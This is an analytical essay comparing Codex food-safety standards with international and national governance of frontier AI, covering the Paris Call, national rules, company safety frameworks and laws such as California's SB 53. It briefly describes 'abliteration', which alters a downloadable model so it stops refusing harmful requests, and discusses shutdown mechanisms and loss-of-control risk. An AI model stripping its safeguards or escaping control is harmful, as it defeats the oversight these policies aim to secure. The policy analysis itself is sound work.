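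The vote did not change the EU's position. That October its agriculture ministers deplored the decision and stressed that the EU strictly prohibited the use of such drugs and imports of meat from treated animals, according to Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012). Some of the largest American pork companies later stopped using ractopamine so that they could sell to China, whose ban was stricter than the Codex limit.

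This is what Drezner's theory predicts when the United States and the EU openly disagree. It also shows a disadvantage of precision. Two governments that disagree about growth drugs can both endorse a principle such as "control significant hazards" without changing what they do, but they cannot both follow a limit of 10 micrograms if one insists on zero. Some of the apparent success of general principles may therefore come from leaving out such disagreements. *The Many Meanings of 'Standard'* (Demortain, 2010) makes a related point about the international principles for analysing food risks. Governments had different ideas of what a common standard was for, and creating one required bridging those differences.

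Whether or not the SPS Agreement made Codex more political, many Codex decisions cannot rest on science alone. *Why would international administrative activity be any less legitimate?*, a legal study of Codex, reaches this conclusion and finds that the commission has wide discretion. When members failed to agree on ractopamine in 2011, USTR, the American trade negotiator's office, complained that "political considerations should not cloud the decisions" of a scientific body. USTR was assuming that science could settle the matter. Scientists can estimate how much of a drug people will eat, but they cannot decide whether a government should allow a drug whose only purpose is to produce leaner meat.

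The hormone votes suggest that the agreement raised the stakes. Members rejected the limits before Codex standards had legal weight and adopted them soon afterwards, when exporters had much more to gain from winning. But the first vote was already contentious, and the transatlantic dispute over hormones had begun in the 1980s, so the agreement probably intensified an existing conflict. Most residue limits cause no such dispute. In 2025 the pesticide committee approved about two hundred of them for adoption at a single session, according to National Law Review's *Codex Alimentarius* (2025).

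### Plans on paper and plans in use

It is harder to establish whether HACCP rules make food safer than whether countries have them. In surveys before the 1996 rule, American meat inspectors found Salmonella on 20 per cent of chicken carcasses. After plants began to apply the rule in 1998, inspectors found the bacteria less often in most kinds of meat. But the rule both required a HACCP plan and set an exact limit on how often Salmonella could turn up in tests, which for chicken was 12 samples out of 51. Either requirement could have caused the fall, or the plants might have been improving anyway after the hamburger outbreak. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not close a plant merely for failing the Salmonella test, which made the exact limit much harder to enforce.

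Codex distinguishes between a HACCP plan, which is a set of documents, and a HACCP system, which exists only if the firm carries out the plan. In 2005, an outbreak of E. coli in South Wales made more than 150 people ill, most of them children, and killed a five-year-old boy. A public inquiry traced it to a butcher who supplied cooked meat to schools. The butcher had a HACCP plan but did not follow it. He used the same vacuum-packing machine for raw and cooked meat and falsified records, and inspectors visited several times without stopping him.

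One butcher's case doesn't show how common this is, but it does show why HACCP is difficult to inspect. A laboratory can measure the pesticide in a sack of rice without trusting the exporter, but an inspector reading a temperature log must either trust that somebody took the temperatures or stay and watch. In Walter's terms, the monitoring cost of HACCP is low only if businesses keep honest records.

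Codex accepts that many small firms lack the expertise to design a food safety plan and lets them adapt a generic one, perhaps from a trade association. It warns that the plan must still fit the firm's own food and processes. It also allows some firms to record only the readings that miss the limit. This saves a lot of paperwork, but an empty log can then mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody checked.

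### Who uses Codex texts, and who lacks the means

Codex has surveyed its members every year since 2022. 134 members, or 71 per cent, replied to the 2024 survey, according to Food Safety News' *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve* (2025). More than 80 per cent of respondents, in both richer and poorer countries, said that Codex texts mostly or completely met their main needs.

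In the survey for FAO's *Use and impact of Codex standards* (2025), poorer countries reported using the texts more for every purpose covered, including writing laws, training people and increasing trade. Richer countries used them selectively, often as a secondary reference. This agrees with the rice study, which measured the limits themselves instead of relying on officials' accounts.

The survey provides much less evidence about conduct, because the respondents are national officials who work with Codex and have every reason to think their work is useful. It also can't show whether general texts do better than exact ones, because it covers different texts each year, such as the principles of food hygiene in 2022 and limits on veterinary drugs in 2024. Only 98 of 189 members replied in 2022, so comparing the answers directly would also mean comparing different groups of countries.

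Members most often blamed a lack of local capacity for not using the texts, followed by a shortage of resources and the time Codex takes to write them. Some also mentioned that the texts are voluntary. This ranking fits the managerial view of Chayes and Chayes, though officials who lacked interest would rather blame a shortage of inspectors.

Other evidence suggests that the shortage is real. FAO asked ten developing countries which pesticides their rice farmers used most. Very few of the pesticides named had a Codex limit for rice, and most of those without one had no national limit either. The governments reported their own answers and used no common method, so the results are only a rough guide. But they imply that a country could match all 82 Codex limits and still have no limit for much of what its farmers spray.

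Capacity also affects who writes the standards. An official from Mauritius recalled on an FAO page that the country's attendance at Codex meetings had been sporadic and depended largely on trust fund money. Countries that rely most on Codex limits often have trouble asking for the ones they need.

Exporters can get around some of these shortages, because a foreign buyer gives them a reason to pay for tests and training themselves. The European Commission's *What is an MRL?* explains that EU residue limits apply equally to imported food, so a rice mill that sells to Europe has to meet them even if its own government checks nothing. FAO's trade model suggests that such requirements can reduce exports from countries whose own limits are looser. A mill that sells only at home has no foreign buyer to satisfy, and its customers depend on the inspectors and laboratories their government can afford.

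## What international guidance on frontier AI asks, and what national rules contain

International guidance on frontier AI resembles the Codex hygiene principles more than the Codex residue limits. None of it contains a figure comparable to the 8 per cent capital ratio, and no international body grades countries on how well they follow it. Much of it is also very new. The two texts that deal most directly with frontier models date from September and November 2026, too recent for any effect to be visible. But we can compare what governments have promised with what their rules contained shortly beforehand.

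### Six texts and whom they address

The OECD's 2019 principles apply to all kinds of AI. The G7 countries produced the first international text specifically about the most capable systems in 2023, through their Hiroshima Process, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The G7's code of conduct for developers lists actions such as testing a model for risks and publishing its limitations. Since 2025 the OECD has invited developers to answer standard questions about how they follow the code, and it publishes their answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but participation is voluntary and each company describes its own conduct.

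In February 2026, the OECD published guidance on due diligence for AI. It applies the steps that the OECD already recommends to multinational companies, which include looking for harm that the business might cause, reducing it and reporting the results. The same month, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi produced a declaration on sharing the benefits of AI. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, it sets out voluntary principles under seven headings, or "chakras". A draft published by the Council of the EU referred to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles".

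In September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked for more in a statement that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
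- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expert evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

The first request is odd because a company can test its own models, but only a government can make testing mandatory. The leaders also set no deadlines and did not say what the thresholds should be.

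| Text | Addressed to | Main requests | Precision | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Governments, and anyone who builds or runs AI | Fair, transparent, safe and accountable AI | Aims only | The OECD collects national policies |
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Developers of the most advanced systems | Test for risks, publish limitations, share information | Names activities but no pass mark | Voluntary company reports, which the OECD publishes |
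| New Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | Countries and international organisations | Share the benefits of AI and cooperate | Aims only | Further cooperation under the seven headings |
| OECD due diligence guidance (February 2026) | Companies that supply, build or use AI | Find, reduce and report harm | Steps to follow but no limits | Companies report on themselves |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Companies, governments and UN members | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports, perhaps a new institution | Names duties but no thresholds or dates | More leaders can endorse it |
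| Paris Call (November 2026) | Developers, governments and researchers | Common evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting | Names duties, many with qualifications | A promised framework, with no date and nobody in charge |

### Which governments signed which text

The New Delhi Declaration has by far the widest support of the three 2026 declarations. By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including the United States, China, Britain and France, according to ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that none of those four countries, nor Japan or India, had signed the September call the day after its release. France, Britain and Japan signed the Paris Call in November, but the United States and China did not.

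The two countries where companies build most frontier models therefore endorsed the text that asks least of those companies. This fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that governments avoid signing agreements they don't intend to keep. It doesn't prove that argument, because a government may decline to sign for other reasons. Britain's prime minister, for example, said in the week of the September call that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement himself during Britain's presidency of the G20.

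Support also varied among the countries that wanted stricter rules. Of the 20 countries on the September list, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway were on the Paris list by 10 November. Others can still join, and perhaps not all 20 were invited.

### What the Paris Call promises

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris meeting on 9 November, and about 50 people took part. Six countries signed the declaration on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

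Companies also signed the call, which is unusual; banks, for example, did not sign the Basel accord. The ten companies on the first day's list included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, so the call covers some of the leading American developers even though their government did not join. Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

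The first promise is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over a model. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This could make monitoring substantially easier, because outsiders could compare one company's results with another's. But the signatories decide what is sensitive, and they would probably be most reluctant to publish the most worrying results.

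Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They made a much weaker promise on independent evaluation, which they will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already test some frontier models before release, by voluntary agreement with the developers. Schwab and colleagues note that evaluators complain of inconsistent access and of getting days instead of weeks to do the work. A developer could keep its promise on independent evaluation without giving evaluators any more time.

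The promise on shutdown is firmer, with no "where appropriate" attached. Developers will make sure they can halt any model operations "within their control", even while they are still training a model or using it only in-house. The call does not specify what should trigger a shutdown, who would order it, or whether anyone outside the company would test the mechanism. It also lists restrictions and pauses as examples, so a developer could arguably comply without being able to shut a model down completely.

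The words "within their control" also leave out models that other people have downloaded. Two signatories, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, have released downloadable models, and neither can switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. For such models, developers only acknowledge the risk that people will remove the safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which alters a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

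On incident reporting, all signatories of the Paris Call are "committed to" information sharing, reporting and early warning, but they only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about them, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Schwab and colleagues argue that a reporting duty is enforceable only if it specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens to those who don't report. The Paris Call has a rough trigger, "serious cyber and AI control incidents", and mentions companies and governments as possible recipients, but it sets no deadline and no consequence for failing to report.

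The governments' promise to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns will be fairly easy to check. In a year, an outsider should be able to find out which of the nine countries have such a channel.

The French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared risk limits. CeSIA had objected to the New Delhi text on similar grounds. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI") predicted that voluntary principles would be abandoned, evaded or ignored. It proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to set common red lines and verify that countries respect them.

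The criticism is accurate as a description of the Paris Call, which has no penalties and appoints nobody to review progress. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch copy list the need for verification among the matters that urgently need results. The Prime Minister of Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), leaves it out, and no version names anyone to do the verifying.

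The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, so the commitment's effect depends largely on national law. It requires very little in a country without such standards.

### What twenty jurisdictions had in July 2026

Schwab and colleagues' study describes national rules just before the two calls. They examined 20 "AI middle powers": the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. No company based in these jurisdictions had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the study's threshold for frontier AI. France and Canada were borderline, because Mistral AI and Cohere train large models but seem to have stayed below that threshold. The study does not cover the United States or China.

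Five researchers looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, and frontier models are the most capable of them. An AI model helped find passages, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. When a completed search found nothing, the researchers recorded an absence to distinguish countries without a rule from countries nobody had checked.

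They found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of these were in binding law that was in force, or

85 ÷ 382 ≈ 22 per cent.

The EU had 26 of the 85 and Brazil had 18, together more than half. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

Coverage looks much broader if provisions are counted regardless of legal force. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the study's four areas, or fifteen if subnational units such as New South Wales are excluded. But Chile's provisions in three areas all come from one bill that has been before its legislature since 2024.

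| Area | What the study found | Where the rules fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing large-scale risks | Provisions in 16 jurisdictions | Fewer than a quarter require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority |
| Evaluating models and verifying claims | 136 provisions in 16 jurisdictions | 6 are in binding law |
| Prohibitions and detecting breaches | 183 provisions, including 127 prohibitions | 56% of the prohibitions don't mention how anyone would detect a breach |
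| Reporting serious incidents | 27 provisions | 3 have both a deadline and a consequence |

Evaluation usually means that a company or agency checks its own work. Of the 136 evaluation provisions, 90 include self-assessment and 30 include assessment by an independent third party; some offer a choice. Most provisions that require safety testing do not specify a benchmark or what would count as failing, so a developer could get an alarming result and still comply.

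Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. Britain's 12 binding provisions are all in its laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on the company that built the model.

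### Whether Korea is an exception

Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. This seems slightly too strong, and South Korea is best treated as a partial exception. In the same study, they count Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the entity that built the model. They also describe Korea as the only jurisdiction to have independently legislated binding rules that link a definition to assessment and evaluation duties.

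The Korean and European laws cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶, and the model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed only the European threshold, so its developer could have duties under the European law but none under the Korean one.

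Korea's AI law also created no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only Korean reporting provision the study found was in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, which should tell their financial supervisor immediately if an AI incident might threaten the wider financial system. At the time of the study, the government was consulting on a further rule for the most powerful models.

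Extending existing supervision in this way is common, as about four in five of the 144 public bodies in the study existed before they took on AI. A financial supervisor already has powers over banks and a working reporting system, so it can act quickly. But its rules cover only the firms it supervises, and may cover only the kinds of harm it already dealt with. If a model failure causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment, firms may not have to report it.

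### When guidance works like an order

The 22 per cent figure may understate how much companies feel obliged to do. None of Japan's 25 provisions was in binding law, but an expert the researchers interviewed said that people who receive guidance from a Japanese ministry understand it to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of screening telecommunications suppliers on national security grounds, where the government issued guidance that did not name its target but everyone understood whom it meant.

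Japan's 2026 guideline on how the government buys and uses generative AI works partly through commercial pressure. Suppliers have to satisfy check sheets that cover testing and conformity, with verification before release and after a major model update. No law requires this, but a company that refuses can lose the contract. The risk of losing a large customer explains compliance quite well, even if Japanese companies have no special respect for ministries. The guideline puts no such pressure on developers that don't sell to the government.

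The study found similar cases elsewhere. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. In Chile, the national consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert there. Labelling a chatbot costs little, and customers can see whether a company has done it, so Walter would have expected relatively good compliance. The Chilean case is therefore weak evidence about whether companies would follow guidance on expensive safety tests conducted in private.

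A Canadian expert told the researchers that Canada's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

This evidence comes from a handful of interviews and expert reviews, and nobody measured how many firms complied. The rest of the study covers only what the texts require. It can't show whether companies file the reports or anyone reads them, so a strict law that nobody enforces would look better in the data than Japanese guidance that every supplier follows. The researchers acknowledge this limit. They also left out defence and national security, where some of the strictest controls may be secret.

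### Whether international guidance shaped national rules

Schwab and colleagues see governments converging on what they regulate but diverging on how they do it. The convergence partly results from the method, because they chose the four areas in advance and searched for provisions that fitted them. Their definitions also draw on the EU's AI Act, the OECD and the Hiroshima Process, which made the EU likely to look the most complete. Even genuine convergence wouldn't prove that international guidance caused it, and the study doesn't test this, though it contains some clues.

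The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the only binding international treaty on the subject, is the clearest example of borrowing from guidance. Its definition of an AI system follows the wording of the OECD's non-binding one. But the convention covers AI in general and imposes no duties specific to general-purpose models on the eight jurisdictions in the study that negotiated or signed it.

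National definitions show less sign of the Hiroshima Process, whose main innovation was to single out systems by capability. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions belong to the Friends of the Hiroshima Process, its group of supporting countries. Seventeen of the 20 define general-purpose AI or a similar class, but only the EU and Korea use a measure of capability to decide which models are covered. The others go by a written description or by what a model produces, such as text or images. This is only mild evidence against the code's influence, because the G7 wrote it for companies and did not ask governments to copy its definitions.

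Most explicit references between the documents are to binding law. Thirty-six of the 101 documents refer to another document in the study. Eight of them cite the AI Act or the law that amended it, and five cite Britain's Online Safety Act. Many of these are probably European and British guidance explaining European and British law. The study did not map non-binding international texts, so a national guideline could have cited the Hiroshima code without appearing in this count.

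The AI Act has had some influence abroad. One Chilean expert described the government's revised bill as closely modelled on it, and an expert reviewer said Switzerland has no rules because it relies on the Act's reach beyond the EU. Outside Korea, other countries took up the Act's classification of high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, but not its separate category for general-purpose models. Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches California's, which may reflect American influence, although it is also an obvious round number.

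Canada has renamed its AI safety institute using the phrase "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", which also appears in the name of the international network of such institutes. Canadian officials are clearly in touch with their counterparts abroad, as Slaughter's account of government networks would lead us to expect, but the shared name doesn't show that Canada tests models differently as a result.

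The Paris Call concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but governments have mostly prohibited other things. Of the 127 national prohibitions, one concerns weapons of mass destruction and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. Most are about manipulation, child safety and human rights, where countries already had laws they could extend. This is the strongest evidence against much international influence so far, because existing domestic law explains the pattern better than international guidance does. Some of the missing prohibitions may be in the national security rules that the count excludes.

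The study is more useful as a baseline for the two later calls. In July, only New South Wales and India had provisions on testing whether people can stop or override an AI system, the subject of the Paris Call's firmest promise. South Africa had no provisions in any of the four areas when its president endorsed mandatory testing in September. Eight of the 20 jurisdictions were on the original September list, so researchers could compare how rules change in those eight and in the other 12. Schwab and colleagues recommend repeating the study after a year.

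Governments that already planned stricter rules were more likely to sign, which would weaken that comparison. Canada may be the most informative case. It signed both calls, but in July it had no provision on reporting serious AI incidents, and the Canadian expert did not expect the government to adopt general AI regulation. If by mid-2027 Canada nevertheless requires developers to report incidents, earlier plans would be a less likely explanation.

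## How voluntary safety frameworks of AI developers entered national law

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish policies on how they would handle dangerous models. The European Union, California and New York have since written similar requirements into their rules. This makes the Seoul promise a good case for testing whether non-binding promises become binding law, unlike the Paris Call, which is too recent to have changed any law.

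A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" level for biological and chemical threats, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches that level if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing the model. At the "Critical" level, where a model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, OpenAI needs safeguards during development too.

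### Company practice came before the guidance

METR proposed voluntary safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first one that September. The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) in late October, just before its AI summit at Bletchley Park. The document describes nine processes, including six that many leading companies had committed to in July. The government presented them as options and required none.

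One of the nine, "responsible capability scaling", closely resembles Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in name and content. Under it, a company would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The paper also recommended thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them.

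In Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks setting out which risks they considered intolerable. In the most extreme circumstances, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). The UK government announced that the companies would publish their frameworks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

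By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six without one (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, TII and Zhipu) and two partial cases, IBM and Samsung.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise made there to publish one can't explain those three frameworks. It probably explains several of the other nine. xAI, for instance, issued a draft on 10 February 2025, the day the French summit opened.

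Developers did less to carry out their promise to stop than their promise to publish frameworks. In METR's comparison, nine of the 12 frameworks had conditions for halting a model's release and eight had conditions for halting its development. Only six had both, although the Seoul commitments called for both.

### What assessors found in the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

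The criteria are demanding and come from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, so a low score partly reflects disagreement about what good practice is. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent. Most companies could therefore do much better by adopting practices their peers already use.

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe", which two observers could easily interpret differently. The British paper was intended to avoid this problem.

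*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five frameworks with general risk management standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and found similar gaps. The frameworks often did not explain why a company had chosen a threshold or how a test result related to the likelihood and severity of harm. The ISO standards also had weaknesses, since their drafters did not have frontier AI in mind and rarely included testing by outsiders.

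In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies, using public evidence and a survey that five of them answered. A panel of seven experts gave these grades for safety frameworks:

| Company | Grade | Published a framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes |
| Meta | C- | Yes |
| xAI | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | No |
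| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No |
| Mistral | F | No |

Mistral and Z.ai, which was called Zhipu when it signed, had both promised a framework in Seoul two years earlier.

All these assessments are based on documents. The Future of Life Institute could not verify what companies reported about themselves, and Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments. A company could therefore get a good grade even if its staff ignore its framework, and would get a bad one if the framework is vague, however careful its staff are. There is better evidence of what companies do when a written commitment becomes inconvenient, because they have to rewrite it.

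### How companies rewrote their promises

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75 per cent, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If we count those as changes too, the share falls to

230 ÷ (306 + 173) ≈ 48 per cent.

Companies loosened existing promises much more often than they tightened them, though their frameworks did not simply shrink. Google DeepMind, for instance, had a threshold for models that could speed up AI research "substantially", and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version of its framework dropped the example and the dates, while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

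Zhu also checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision. For 64 per cent of changes, the account did not make clear what had changed and in which direction, although about half of those accounts mentioned the general kind of commitment. Weakened commitments were harder to spot than strengthened ones.

Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models' codes differed fairly often on whether a company had announced a change but seldom on whether a commitment had become weaker, so the finding about weakening is more reliable than the one about announcements.

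The most consequential revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its framework now commits it only to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. Zhu counted 86 material changes in the revision, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were additions. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but it did not publish a marked-up comparison of the two versions, although it has done so for most of its other revisions.

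The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pause commitments. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

One reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone loses customers and researchers to rivals who may be less careful, so its pause might not make anyone safer. But if every company waits for the others, none ever has to stop. Downs and colleagues would have expected the change. Companies gave up almost nothing by promising to pause in 2024, when no model was near the thresholds, but by 2026 a company that kept the promise could have lost its position in the market.

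### What the new rules kept and what they made exact

Europe and three other jurisdictions had meanwhile made parts of the idea binding.

| Text | What it took over | What it made exact | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | A framework with risk levels, testing and a rule for stopping | A yearly review, and updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days | The AI Office, under the AI Act |
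| California's SB 53 (2025) | A published framework with thresholds and safeguards | Which companies it covers, and 15 days to report an incident | The state's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | A framework and incident reports | About 72 hours to report an incident | The state's attorney general |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (2025) | Risk assessment for the most powerful models | A threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations | The science ministry |

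The European code keeps the most of what companies promised in Seoul. Signing it is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. According to METR, signatories must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They should go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but each company still chooses its own criteria for that judgement.

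California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and comply with a framework that describes how they set thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside testers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of any such company's annual revenue.

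SB 53 gave legal force to the promise to publish a safety framework, but not to the promise to halt a dangerous model. It does not set any capability thresholds or require a company to stop if its safeguards fail. A company's framework could say that it will consider its competitors' behaviour before pausing, and the company would comply just by considering it. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

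The duty to comply gives companies a reason to promise less, since the state can't fine them for breaking a promise they have removed. There is no sign of this in the data so far. Among the revisions that came with an explanation, Zhu found that weakening made up 78 per cent of changes to existing commitments before the law took effect and 72 per cent afterwards. But the comparison covers only eight such revisions, so it could easily miss an effect.

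Legislators accepted some of SB 53's gaps to get it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed their concessions to the bill's opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. A developer now has to report the theft of a frontier model as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury.

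New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Two months earlier, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, had pointed out that similar laws in two large states would be easier to defend against a federal attempt to override them. That is a domestic reason for the two states to converge, with or without international guidance.

South Korea's law has applied since January 2026. It adopted the idea of assessing the risks of very powerful models more than that of a published company policy.

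### How much the laws rely on international standards

SB 53 requires companies to describe how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but it names no standard. Existing international standards fit frontier AI poorly, so a company that wanted to follow them closely would find little in them to apply. California's technology department must also consider international standards each year when it recommends changes to the law's definitions. This could matter more if a body such as ISO later writes a standard for frontier models.

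The law's definition of an AI model closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system, without mentioning the OECD. So international guidance affected the law's wording, but this has little effect on what companies must do.

The EU's AI Act requires those overseeing the code of practice to take international approaches into account. The Seoul commitments could therefore have influenced the code, but the requirement doesn't show how much they did. The drafters could equally have drawn on companies' own frameworks.

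### China has similar elements but fewer company promises

Chinese frameworks contain several of the same elements. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that the Chinese standards committee TC260 has a separate tier for advanced systems at around 10²⁶ operations. It also describes a framework by the Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI that calls for testing for extreme risks before release. According to the article, Chinese frameworks also require developers to report serious incidents quickly.

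Leading Chinese companies have published much less. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, but none had a framework by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute attributed the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own efforts. The commitments therefore had little visible effect on these companies, even though Chinese standard-setters and researchers were working with similar ideas.

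One possible explanation is that AI safety researchers in different countries read the same papers and worry about the same threats. GCSP's article describes the national rules as "emerging independently". If so, governments would have adopted some of these elements without any summit. But the article gives no evidence of how the texts came about, and officials and researchers from several of these countries have met at the summits since 2023.

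### The American framework that was voluntary in name

Unlike California, the federal government chose a voluntary approach. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release. The order focuses on cybersecurity and explicitly rejects mandatory licensing, as GCSP's article explains.

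Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that same month, and within days the Commerce Department used export controls to have it suspended on national security grounds. Similar restrictions later applied to a new OpenAI model, according to the Future of Life Institute.

A company that has seen the US government suspend a rival's new model has a strong reason to cooperate with a "voluntary" framework. Companies similarly understand guidance from some Japanese ministries as an order, but Washington had openly demonstrated its power by suspending the model.

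This case fits the outside pressure explanation much better than the idea that soft law gradually hardens. Officials used an existing power over exports, apparently because they were worried about what the models could do. They did not make the companies' published thresholds binding. The companies had less control over the result than they would have under SB 53, which lets them write their own rules.

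### Whether the summit, the companies or domestic politics did the work

California was considering safety rules before the Seoul summit. Senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required companies to have safety protocols before training very large models, and it would have created a state board to oversee those protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 implements much of what they recommended. The experts' report and the negotiations over SB 53 explain the bill's timing and limits better than the Seoul summit does.

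Companies supplied more of SB 53's content. According to the bill's findings, the major developers have "voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, and the only shortcoming listed is that not all companies report consistently enough. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as one that "codifies these voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear which commitments the office meant, because all four had signed both the Seoul text and an earlier American one in July 2023.

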